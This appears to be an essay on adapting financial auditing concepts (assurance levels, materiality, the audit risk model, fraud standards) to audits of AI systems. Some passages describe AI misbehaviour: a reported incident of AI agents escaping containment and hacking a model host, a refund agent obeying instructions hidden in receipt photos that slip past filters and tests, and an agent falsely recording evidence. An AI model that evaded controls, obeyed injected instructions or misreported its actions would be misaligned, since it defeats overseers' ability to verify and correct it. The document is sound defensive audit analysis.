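The results table on HackerRank's website also contradicts itself. It gives a total of 1,184 Asian applicants, but lists 924 Asian men and 697 Asian women who are not Hispanic. It also gives identical figures for Black men and Black women (807 applicants and a rate of 75.6%). Someone may have introduced these errors while copying the report to the website. But the auditors examined the summary of results, among other statements, for material misstatement, and a reader who relies on the published version cannot tell which figures they approved.

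Large accounting firms sell similar work. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises an "AI Risk Report" performed under AICPA standards, but a buyer cannot tell from that description whether to expect an examination or a review. European Union lawmakers, by contrast, required reasonable assurance for audits of very large platforms.

### Whether readers notice the difference

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with sustainability reports, for which companies often choose the assurance level themselves. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published a sustainability report for 2023 had at least part of it assured. Fewer than 10% of reporting companies in the wider Russell 1000 index chose reasonable assurance.

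Bhaskar and colleagues showed a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use to 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors. Each participant also read an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance, then rated their confidence in the disclosure on 11-point scales. Students who read a limited assurance report were less confident than students who read a reasonable assurance report, but more confident than auditors who read a limited assurance report. With reasonable assurance, students and auditors did not differ significantly.

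The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. The test of whether it depended on the assurance level gave a p-value of 0.042, but the test was one-sided, counting only differences in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-sided test would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold. The study also assumes that the auditors had the correct amount of confidence, which is reasonable but unproven.

The experiment may also make ordinary readers seem more attentive to the assurance level than they are. Participants had to answer questions about the level correctly before they could continue, and those who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. The results therefore describe people who knew the level, whereas a customer who skims an AI vendor's report may not notice it.

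*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) found that the level of assurance strongly affected business students in Egypt. With reasonable assurance, they relied more on the information, were more willing to invest and valued the shares more highly. Their reactions did not differ significantly between audit firms and other assurers, and reasonable assurance from a non-audit firm produced better reactions than limited assurance from an audit firm. If buyers of AI systems react in the same way, an AI auditor with no accounting background could gain a lot of trust just by writing "reasonable assurance" in its report.

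The Egyptian students also rated the company's sustainability performance more highly when the assurance was reasonable. The American experiment found weaker evidence that students considered managers who had chosen reasonable assurance more credible, while the auditors saw no difference. Both results look like milder forms of the mistake about "limited quality", in which readers take the amount of checking as a sign of how good the company is. That inference has some basis, since a company with something to hide has a reason to avoid close scrutiny, but many companies choose limited assurance because it is the norm.

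Professional readers also seem able to distinguish the two levels. *Assurance on CSR reports* (Quick and Inwinkl, 2020) found that bank directors could do so and preferred reasonable assurance. In some other experiments, however, the level alone made no significant difference to how credible readers found the information. On balance, readers who are told the level probably react to it, but they may still trust limited assurance too much. This matters for AI because a voluntary market for AI assurance could easily settle on limited assurance, as the market for sustainability reports has.

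### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with the option of switching off some safety filters, and a small amount of internal information | Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment |
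| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of one or more systems, internal safety documents and interviews across departments | Auditors can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Auditors can catch most concealment, but not a sophisticated scheme that compromises their monitoring tools |
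| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Auditors can detect deliberate deception even by a well-funded company, short of entirely new techniques |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These could be, for example, companies that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the state of the art. They have AAL-4 in mind for very high stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

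When Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal, practice was at the bottom of this scale. Some recent assessments had reached AAL-1, which they concede would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

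Both scales use the word "limited", which is misleading because they measure different things. ISAE 3000 grades how confident the auditor is in a stated claim. The AALs also grade how much of the company the auditor examined, with what access and for how long, and how determined a deceiver the audit is meant to withstand. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on the loan-refusal claim after a few weeks' work at a single lender, but an engagement that short and narrow would look more like AAL-1 on the other scale.

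AAL-1 also differs from limited assurance. It involves direct tests of the model, which a limited assurance engagement might not include. But at both assurance levels, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to approach the client's statements with scepticism and to compare important written statements with the other evidence. An AAL-1 auditor who took such statements at face value would not meet these requirements.

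The conclusions also differ. Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-1 is a statement that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It is worded negatively, like a limited assurance conclusion, but it covers only what the testers failed to find and omits the company's claim and the criteria. In their AAL-2 example, which is closer to an ordinary assurance conclusion, the auditors state that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. These claims are about measurements and records, and with precise criteria an auditor could give reasonable assurance on them.

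The broader scale addresses a weakness in the two-level one, which does not show how much the auditor left out. A developer could obtain reasonable assurance on its best-behaved public model while using a riskier one internally, and readers might take the opinion as a judgment of the whole company. ISAE 3000 offers some protection, since an auditor asked to report on one part of a subject may need to consider whether the company is leaving out more important parts with worse results.

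If a report combines everything into one grade, a reader cannot tell which element lowered it. An auditor might have full access to one model but none to the rest of the company, or broad access for only three weeks. A report on a frontier developer could avoid this problem by giving each claim its own ISAE 3000 level and separately listing the systems covered, the access granted, the dates of the work and the kinds of deception the auditor tried to rule out.

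## Deciding which AI errors are material

Once the vendor and the auditor have agreed on a claim and a level of assurance, the auditor has to decide how wrong the claim can be before it matters. Under ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, a misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably affect decisions by the report's intended users. The auditor considers these users' shared needs and normally disregards the special interests of any one user. The auditor may also assume that users know the subject reasonably well, read with some care and understand that some measurements are uncertain.

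Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what readers need, not on how much work the auditor does. The lender's 180 unreviewed loan refusals would matter just as much in a limited assurance engagement.

### How financial auditors set the threshold

Financial auditors usually start setting a materiality threshold by taking a percentage of a figure that readers care about. ISA 320, the international standard on materiality in financial audits, gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit body. If a company barely breaks even, 5% of its profit is so small that almost any error would be material, so the auditor would probably use revenue or assets instead.

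Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of 2 million, and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of that, or 100,000. If the auditor designed tests to catch only single errors of that size, they could miss one error of 80,000 and another of 75,000, which together come to 155,000. The auditor therefore plans the work around a lower figure, known as performance materiality, of perhaps 70,000. The gap between the two figures leaves some room for smaller errors that the tests may still miss.

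The auditor may also set a much lower cut-off, say 5,000, and ignore errors below it as "clearly trivial". The auditor lists the errors above the cut-off that the company does not correct, and considers their total. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) gives the example of a company with an overall threshold of 5,000 units and errors of 930, 385, 740 and 2,960 units at its four production sites. Each error is below the threshold, but they add up to 5,015, so the company's information as a whole is materially wrong.

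Some errors are material whatever their size. Under ISAE 3000, auditors should consider whether an error was deliberate, whether it affects compliance with the law, how many people the subject affects and whether a result has missed a stated threshold. In another example from the IAASB's guidance, a chief executive earns a bonus if customer satisfaction reaches 75%. The company reports 77%, but the correct score is 74%. The three-point error is probably material because it makes a missed target look met. If the target had been 90%, the same error might not matter, since the company would have reported a miss anyway.

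### AI errors have no common unit

The stock error and the bad debt at Dephta had different causes, but the auditors could add them up because both changed its profit. A general-purpose chatbot might give the wrong date for a treaty, refuse a harmless request because of the user's dialect, and recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. Counting these as three errors treats them as equally bad, and there is no accepted rate for converting one into another. According to the IAASB's guidance, auditors probably cannot sensibly add errors about hazardous waste to errors about harmless waste, even when both are measured in the same physical unit, because readers tolerate them differently.

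Percentages also become misleading at high volumes. If the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, a 5% limit on failures would allow 500,000 of them to fail. Even a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year. If these are wrong treaty dates, a corporate customer may not care, but if they are dangerous doses, it would probably stop using the product. The overall rate can also hide where failures occur. If only 20,000 of the daily conversations are about doses, and all 1,000 failures are among them, the failure rate on that topic is 5%.

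Using 5% as a permitted failure rate also treats the model's mistakes as misstatements by the vendor. In a financial audit, the 5% limits how far the reported profit can be from the correct figure. The equivalent for the chatbot would limit the error in the vendor's reported failure rate. If the vendor reports 1,000 failures a day and the auditor allows an error of 5%, the correct number must be between 950 and 1,050.

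An AI audit therefore needs two limits. If the claim is that the model's performance is acceptable, the criteria should state how often the model may fail. Materiality determines how inaccurate the claim itself may be. People who propose a "materiality threshold" for AI can easily confuse the two.

### A tolerance for each claim

The simplest alternative to a single threshold is to set one for each claim. Brown's fairness claim already has its own tolerance, and the IAASB's guidance lets auditors consider unrelated indicators separately, each with its own percentage. The chatbot's vendor could report how accurately the chatbot answers a fixed set of questions, how often it wrongly refuses and how often it gives dangerous medical answers. The auditor might allow an error of one percentage point in the accuracy figure and a much smaller error in the rate of dangerous answers.

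This can work for narrow claims and doesn't require converting one kind of harm into another. However, someone still has to justify each tolerance by showing how large an error would change a reader's decision. A buyer choosing between two models with accuracy scores of 91% and 92% needs a tighter tolerance than a buyer who only wants to know that a model scores above 80%.

According to the IAASB's guidance, a report as a whole may also mislead even if no single part is materially wrong. For example, a vendor might make ten claims, each slightly flattering but within its own tolerance, that together give readers a false impression. A similar problem arises when a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must judge how important the tenth provision is, and an auditor of an AI system would have to do the same.

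### Frequency multiplied by severity

Another option is to create the missing unit by giving each kind of failure a severity weight and multiplying that weight by the number of failures of that kind. The invented figures below compare two versions of the chatbot.

| Failure | Weight | Version A, failures per day | Version B, failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
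| Biased refusal | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous advice | 1,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Weighted total | | 290,000 | 280,000 |

Version B has the better total even though it gives dangerous advice nearly three times as often, because it makes fewer harmless mistakes. If the weight for dangerous advice were 2,000, the totals would be 340,000 for version A and 420,000 for version B, and the ranking would reverse. A vendor that set the weight after seeing the figures could therefore choose which version ranked higher.

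Severity weights are probably good enough to help an auditor decide where to test most, but they are too arbitrary to determine whether the auditor can sign a clean opinion, unless a recognised body fixes them in advance. Financial accounts also contain contestable valuations, such as a company's estimate of what a court will award for an injury, but accounting standards constrain those estimates. Nobody has set comparable rules for the harm in a biased refusal.

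### Separate limits for groups

An overall figure can hide poor results for a small group, as with the Hispanic women in the CV-screening example. Suppose 98% of the chatbot's conversations are in major languages and 1% of those contain wrong answers, while the other 2% are in less common languages and 10% of those contain wrong answers. The overall error rate is 1.18%, which would meet a limit of 2%, but the rate for speakers of the less common languages is five times that limit.

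Setting limits for each group solves this problem, but the auditor then needs enough data on each group, and some groups will appear to exceed their limits by chance. If an auditor ran 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. Leaving out small groups reduces the noise but may exclude the people with the most at stake. Under the IAASB's guidance, a matter affecting only a few people can still be material. Its example is a small community whose water supply a company has contaminated with radioactive waste.

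An auditor could name the main groups in advance and apply a limit to each. For smaller groups, the vendor could disclose the results with their uncertainty, and the auditor could investigate any large gap before deciding whether it is real.

### Zero tolerance for named harms

For a few harms, one case may be enough to change a reader's decision. These could include sexual images of children or working instructions for a nerve agent. Financial auditors already treat some errors as material by nature, and the IAASB's guidance says that a percentage threshold may be inappropriate for numbers that are often very small, such as fatality counts.

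Zero tolerance does not let an auditor conclude that such a failure never happens. At 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a billion would produce a failure about every 100 days, and a test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it. The rule is more useful for judging known cases. If a vendor states that it has disclosed every confirmed case from the first half of 2026 but omits one, the auditor can treat the statement as materially wrong without calculating what percentage one case represents.

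This gives the vendor a reason not to look for cases, so the criteria should also specify a search, such as reviewing every user complaint and scanning a set number of conversations. The list of named harms also has to be short. If it included wrong treaty dates, every chatbot would fail and readers could not tell a good one from a bad one.

### The four-fifths rule

Legal thresholds are attractive because a public authority has already chosen them. The 0.8 figure in the CV-screening example comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths for any group as evidence of adverse impact.

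Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers. The ratio also doesn't show how many people a gap affects. If an employer selects 75% of men and 60% of women, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and passes, but 150 fewer women are selected per 1,000 applicants than at the men's rate. If it selects 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio is 0.67 and fails, although the difference is only 10 women per 1,000.

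An auditor can still use the rule to judge an error in a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor reports a ratio of 0.81 and the correct figure is 0.79. The error is small but probably material, because it puts the result on the wrong side of a threshold that employers watch. An error of the same size might not be material if the vendor reported 0.95 and the correct figure was 0.93. The same reasoning applies in the example of the chief executive's bonus.

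The legal importance of the line can also change while its effect on applicants stays the same. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, the part of discrimination law that includes the four-fifths rule. An employer might therefore worry less about a ratio of 0.7, even though the model does the same harm to a Hispanic woman it unfairly rejects.

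### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains two possible substitutes for materiality. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The first is the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

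- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An auditor who used this definition as a materiality threshold would ignore most of what can go wrong with a chatbot. If 60 people died after separate conversations in which the chatbot recommended the wrong dose, the deaths would probably not count, because they did not arise from a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the definition's list. The definition also uses "material" and "materially" without explaining them, so an auditor could not rely on it alone to decide which errors are material.

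In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

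The reaction suggests that many people considered the hack important. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The state's attorney general later sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same incident was reportable in the European Union, though future ones might not be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

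SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in two parts of the law. The whistleblower protections include theft of a model's weights that leads only to property damage, but the incident-reporting requirements include theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore truthfully say it had no reportable incidents after a theft that most customers would want to know about. An auditor who judged materiality only by the legal definition would let that statement stand without further explanation.

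The second stand-in is closer to what auditors do, because it concerns whether a statement is accurate and doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer says it ran all ten of its promised tests before release but ran only nine, the statement could be materially false even if the model is safe.

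The California Legislature did not define "materially" here either, so an auditor cannot look up whether one missing test out of ten is material. The law also exempts reasonable statements that the developer made in good faith. ISAE 3000 has no such exemption, so an auditor might have to modify the conclusion because of a statement that broke no law.

An error that hides a breach of the law is likely to be material, but an error below the legal threshold may be material too. Auditors will have to use their own judgement where the law doesn't settle the question, as they did in the European Union's platform audits, where, according to Brown, each firm developed its own criteria for what was sufficient.

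### When the people harmed never read the report

All of these tests depend on whose decisions count. When many people could read a report, ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant and common interests. For the CV-screening model, these would probably be the employers that buy it. Rejected applicants will never see the report or base a decision on it, so an error that harms only them might seem immaterial.

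One answer is that employers care about applicants because applicants can sue. The IAASB's guidance applies this reasoning to the community with the contaminated water, whose lawsuit could have a material effect on the company and its other stakeholders. But this reasoning protects people only as far as they can cost the company money, and an applicant who does not know that a model rejected them is unlikely to sue. Elsewhere, the guidance treats local communities as users in their own right, and says they may care more about whether a company endangered their health than about the size of its fine.

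Under the *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, if the criteria require the company to consider the needs of different subgroups of users, all of those subgroups are intended users. The auditor may then need to set materiality for the group that tolerates the least error. For example, a hospital might accept a model that omits a detail from 2% of its summaries of patient records, because doctors can check the originals, but patients with drug allergies would not accept that rate for allergy warnings. If the criteria name patients as users, the auditor would have good reason to apply a much stricter threshold to claims about those warnings.

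ISAE 3000 also allows users' representatives to help determine what an engagement should cover, so a patients' association or a trade union could speak for people who will never read the report. The most cautious group could then set a threshold that is too expensive to meet for every claim. Applying that threshold only to the claims that affect the group would limit the cost. A regulator could represent the public instead, but only within its mandate, which can be narrow, as the bias criteria from Germany's BSI show.

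### When the margin of error exceeds the threshold

Suppose a vendor claims that its model answers 92% of customers' questions correctly, and a difference of more than one percentage point would change buyers' decisions. The vendor tested the model on a random sample of 500 questions, and the model got 460 right. The margin of error is about 2.4 points at the 95% confidence level. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89.6% to 94.4%, so the test cannot show whether the claim is materially wrong.

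The auditor cannot solve this by raising the threshold to 2.4 points. Under the IAASB's guidance, inherent uncertainty does not affect materiality, because buyers' needs do not change when a measurement is difficult. Uncertainty is also not a misstatement in itself. The guidance gives the example of a company that reports its greenhouse gas emissions to within 5% and its carbon offsets to within 12%. Both figures may be precise enough for readers if the company discloses the margins.

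The guidance treats uncertainty differently when the company could have avoided it. If the criteria require the actual distances that employees flew, and the company instead uses average distances for long and short flights, the error is a misstatement. Much of the uncertainty in AI scores is also avoidable. The vendor in the example could reduce its margin to about one point by testing roughly 2,800 questions, and the auditor should normally ask for this before accepting a vaguer claim. Other uncertainty is harder to remove, such as disagreement between expert reviewers about whether an answer is correct.

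If the margin stays too wide, the vendor can make a narrower claim. "The model answered 460 of these 500 questions correctly" has no sampling error, though buyers learn less from it about how the model would handle their own customers' questions. The vendor could also report the whole range, if a range of almost five points is still useful to buyers. This evidence would not support a claim that the model meets a 90% minimum, because the range extends below 90%. It would give even less support to a claim that the model is more accurate than a rival that scored 91% on a similar test, because each score's margin of error is larger than the gap between them.

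## The audit risk model applied to AI

Once auditors have decided how large an error matters, they have to decide how much testing to do. Financial auditors often plan this with a formula known as the audit risk model:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk, the chance of a clean opinion on a materially wrong claim, is thus the product of three other risks. The American audit regulator's standard on the subject, the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), defines them:

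- Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to material misstatement before anyone takes the company's controls into account.
- Control risk is the chance that those controls will neither prevent a material misstatement nor catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk depends on the auditor's work, so the auditor adjusts it. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, cautiously sets inherent risk at 100% and puts control risk at 40%. Detection risk can then be at most 12.5%, because 100% × 40% × 12.5% = 5%. If the controls were worthless, the limit would fall to 5% and the auditor would have to test more.

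ISAE 3000 applies the same three components to non-financial subjects and calls the overall risk "engagement risk" (Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition). The European Union's Regulation 2024/436 also defines these components for audits of large online platforms.

*The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces the formula to statistical sampling. In 1972, Elliott and Rogers described an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor may mistakenly reject correct accounts or accept materially wrong ones. They considered the second mistake critical, and argued that auditors could safely test fewer items if the client had good controls or other procedures addressed the same risk. Anderson added inherent risk in 1977. The AICPA left it out of its 1981 formula by setting it at 100%, saying it was difficult and costly to quantify, but included it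 in the three-term version of 1983.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI customer-service agent that can pay refunds on its own. The vendor claims that the agent followed the retailer's written refund policy from January to June 2026. The auditor will treat the claim as materially wrong if 3% or more of the refunds broke the policy.

The inherent risk comes from what the agent can do and where it works. It reads messages from strangers who stand to gain by deceiving it, and it can give them money. The same model would pose no refund risk if it could only answer questions about opening hours. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, similarly compares a financial firm that holds securities with a manufacturer of two-ton concrete supports. Securities left on office tables would soon be stolen, but the supports are so hard to steal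 that armed guards would be a waste of money. The supports have the higher valuation risk, because their cost depends on steel imports and exchange rates, while securities have a market price.

The refund agent's inherent risk also varies from claim to claim. An auditor can use bank records to check whether the retailer paid a refund, but it is much harder to establish whether the customer's kettle arrived broken. An auditor who sets inherent risk at 100% gives no credit for the possibility that the claim would be true without controls. This doesn't mean that the auditor expects every refund to break the policy.

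Control risk depends on the vendor's safeguards. A filter screens messages for known tricks, a monitor flags unusual daily totals, and an employee must approve any refund above $200. A customer might get around these controls with a new trick or by asking for four refunds of $190, and a tired employee might approve requests without reading them. The auditor tests the controls by sending the agent trick messages, trying to split a large refund and watching the employee at work, then sets control risk at 40%.

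The concept of control risk is less useful when the claim is itself about a control, as ISAE 3000 points out. For example, if the claim is that "an employee approves every refund above $200", the approval step is the subject of the audit.

To limit detection risk, the auditor checks a random sample of refunds against the policy and accepts the claim only if every refund in the sample complied. If 3% of all refunds broke the policy, a sample of 69 would contain no breaches about 12% of the time, which is just within the 12.5% limit. With inherent risk at 100%, the required sample size depends on control risk as follows.

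| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Refunds to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 99 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 69 |
| 10% | 50% | 23 |

These sample sizes account only for the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. An auditor can also pick a bad refund and fail to recognise it, perhaps by misreading the policy. According to Prinsloo, the AICPA's 1981 formula assumed that a firm's quality control would make such mistakes negligible. That assumption is optimistic for AI audits, given the shortage of qualified practitioners that Brown describes.

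### Percentages based on judgement

The auditor did not measure the 40% control risk. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. In a 1976 survey that Prinsloo cites, only 29% of practitioners had tried to quantify the risk of missing a material error, and the share had not grown by 1984. In a 1988 experiment, auditors' estimates of the separate components implied an audit risk of 1%, but they intuitively estimated it at 5%. Another study found that auditors assessed control risk as lower when they used numbers than when they used words such as "low" or "high".

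If the refund agent's control risk is really 60%, a detection risk of 12.5% gives an audit risk of 7.5%. A financial auditor can check such estimates against previous years' audits of the same client and against similar companies. The refund agent may have no comparable history, and a model update in April could make control test results from March obsolete.

Inherent risk is the easiest term to abuse. An auditor who lowered it from 100% to 50% without any new evidence would cut the required sample from 69 refunds to 46. Leslie reports that some members of an AICPA task force feared auditors would do this to reduce their work in "highly competitive situations". AI auditing could easily become that competitive, given the opinion shopping that Lam and colleagues describe.

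### When one cause defeats both controls and tests

Multiplying the three risks gives the right answer only if they are independent, and Prinsloo reviews decades of research that casts doubt on their independence. Weak controls make errors more likely and also make the company's records less reliable for an auditor looking for unusual figures. Morton and Felix pointed out in 1991 that management's integrity affects all three risks.

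Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases and found that their ratings of inherent risk and control risk were positively correlated. Messier and Austen took this as a sign that auditors recognise that the two risks are dependent and allow for it. An earlier study of one firm's audit files, which Prinsloo also describes, found no significant association, but those auditors had mostly set control risk at its maximum, which left little variation to study.

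ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), Singapore's version of the international standard, now requires auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately. Assessing the risks separately doesn't make them independent, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) warns that the model does not work properly unless auditors consider its components in relation to each other.

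In the refund example, suppose the agent obeys instructions that customers have hidden in photos of receipts. The control, a filter, misses them because it reads only text. The auditor's test also relies on text. It checks each refund against the agent's written summary of the case, which describes the photo as valid proof of purchase, so it misses the instructions too.

Suppose a hidden cause like this is present in 10% of cases, and the original figures hold in the other 90%. The true audit risk is then:

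> 90% × 5% + 10% × 100% = 14.5%

Even an auditor who knew the correct average for each term would underestimate this risk. The average control risk is 46% and the average detection risk is 21.25%. Their product is 9.8%, which is too low because the controls and the tests tend to fail together.

Checking more refunds in the same way would not solve the problem. Quadrupling the sample to 276 would reduce the true risk only to about 10%. Keeping the original sample but also opening the photos would reduce it to 9.5%, if this exposed the hidden cause half the time.

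The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows how common such causes are in deployed AI systems. But there is reason to expect more of them than in financial audits, because a vendor may build the agent, the filter and the monitor on the same model, and the auditor may use the same public list of tricks as the vendor. A financial auditor, by contrast, can often compare the company's records with evidence from a bank or customer whose systems are separate from the company's.

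### What a clean result means

The formula gives the chance, before the audit starts, that a material error exists and will get past both the controls and the auditor. Someone reading a clean report wants to know how likely the claim is to be wrong given that the auditor found nothing. Leslie calculates this second figure as:

> risk after a clean result = (IR × CR × DR) ÷ [(IR × CR × DR) + (1 − IR)]

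Here IR, CR and DR are inherent, control and detection risk. In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75%, control risk is 30%, and two kinds of audit test together give a detection risk of 10%. The ordinary formula puts audit risk at 2.25%. But there was a 25% chance that no material error existed in the first place, so the risk after a clean result is 2.25 ÷ 27.25, or 8.26%. If an error were certain, a clean result would always be wrong, but the ordinary formula would give a risk of 3%.

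Leslie's method assumes the auditor has confirmed that the controls caught no material error either. In the refund example, the auditor could check the log of blocked payments. If the controls had blocked many bad refunds, they might have made the vendor's claim true, and Leslie's figure would be too pessimistic.

An auditor who sets the refund agent's inherent risk at 100% can therefore mean it only as a precaution. If the real figure is 50%, the risk after a clean result is 4.8%, close to the 5% target, but if it is 90%, the risk is 31%. For a new agent that pays money to strangers, an auditor might well believe that a material error is more likely than not without controls, and in that range the ordinary formula can badly understate the risk.

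### The model as a planning aid

Defenders of the model reply that it is only a planning aid. IFAC says that some auditors find a mathematical model useful when planning their procedures. The PCAOB calls audit risk "a function" of the risk of misstatement and detection risk, but gives no formula for multiplying them. According to Prinsloo, the AICPA itself cautioned that the formula omitted some relevant factors.

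The basic relationship is useful even if the percentages are unreliable. If the auditor finds that the retailer's employee approves refunds without reading the requests, the auditor should check more of those refunds, whether control risk is 60% or 70%.

Leslie was not satisfied with this defence and argued that auditors should plan with a model that is also suitable for judging the results. Otherwise they may do too little work, find nothing and assume they have met their target. Kinney showed in 1983 that the formula can also understate the risk when an auditor gets a bad result, extends the sample and then accepts the claim. A similar problem could arise if the refund agent's vendor fixed each failure the auditor found and kept asking for new tests until the agent passed.

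The planning defence is reasonable for dividing effort among known risks. It is weaker when the risks share a hidden cause, because an auditor who treats them as independent will plan more of the same tests. An AI auditor could still use the three terms to list what might go wrong, then look for any single cause that would make both the controls and the tests fail. The auditor should leave the resulting percentage out of the signed report, because readers could mistake it for a measurement.

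### When the developer misleads the auditor

Statistical theory treats errors as accidents, and Shibano objected in 1990, as Prinsloo recounts, that the audit risk model leaves out the possibility that a company will try to deceive its auditor. Auditing standards address this by separately requiring auditors to consider fraud. The latest version of this requirement is in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The IAASB says the standard requires auditors to use a "fraud lens" when they assess risks.

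Under this standard, auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud, even though fraud is harder to detect than error. Fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because they can often alter records or override controls. The standard also states that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud. It covers only financial audits, but its reasoning applies to AI claims, which can also be deliberately false.

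The refund agent's vendor could give the auditor a stricter version of the agent than the one customers use. The vendor could also delete bad refunds from the list before the auditor draws a sample. Checking 690 refunds would then be no better than checking 69. Such deception acts as a common cause designed to defeat the audit.

*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, tells auditors to evaluate how management could commit or conceal fraud. An auditor of the refund agent could get the list of refunds directly from the retailer's payment processor and contact the live agent unannounced, posing as a customer. The revised fraud standard also requires auditors to review how management's earlier estimates turned out. An AI auditor could similarly compare the vendor's past predictions of the breach rate with what later happened.

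Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics instead of only checking the developer's, and want safeguards against gaming the audit criteria. These measures would make deception harder but not impossible. IFAC acknowledges that auditors are not trained to authenticate documents and have no legal power of search, so a properly conducted audit may miss a carefully organised fraud. IFAC still does not accept this as an excuse for relying on unpersuasive evidence.

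### When the system misleads the auditor

The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act by individuals, such as managers, employees or third parties, who use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An AI agent does not fit this definition. If the refund agent records that a customer sent a receipt when none arrived, and no person intended this, the resulting misstatement is probably an error under the standard.

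As in a fraud, the auditor still has to deal with false evidence that looks genuine. The agent could make another false statement if asked to explain the refund, so the auditor should look for the receipt in the retailer's file storage and treat the agent's account of its actions as a claim that needs checking.

A similar problem affects controls. Companies often have one employee request a payment and another approve it, so that neither can steal alone. IFAC notes that employees can defeat such controls by colluding. If a vendor uses one copy of a model to propose refunds and another to approve them, the control can fail without collusion, because a message that causes one copy to propose an improper refund will probably cause the other to approve it. A fixed spending limit in the payment system would be a more independent control, since no message to the model can change it.

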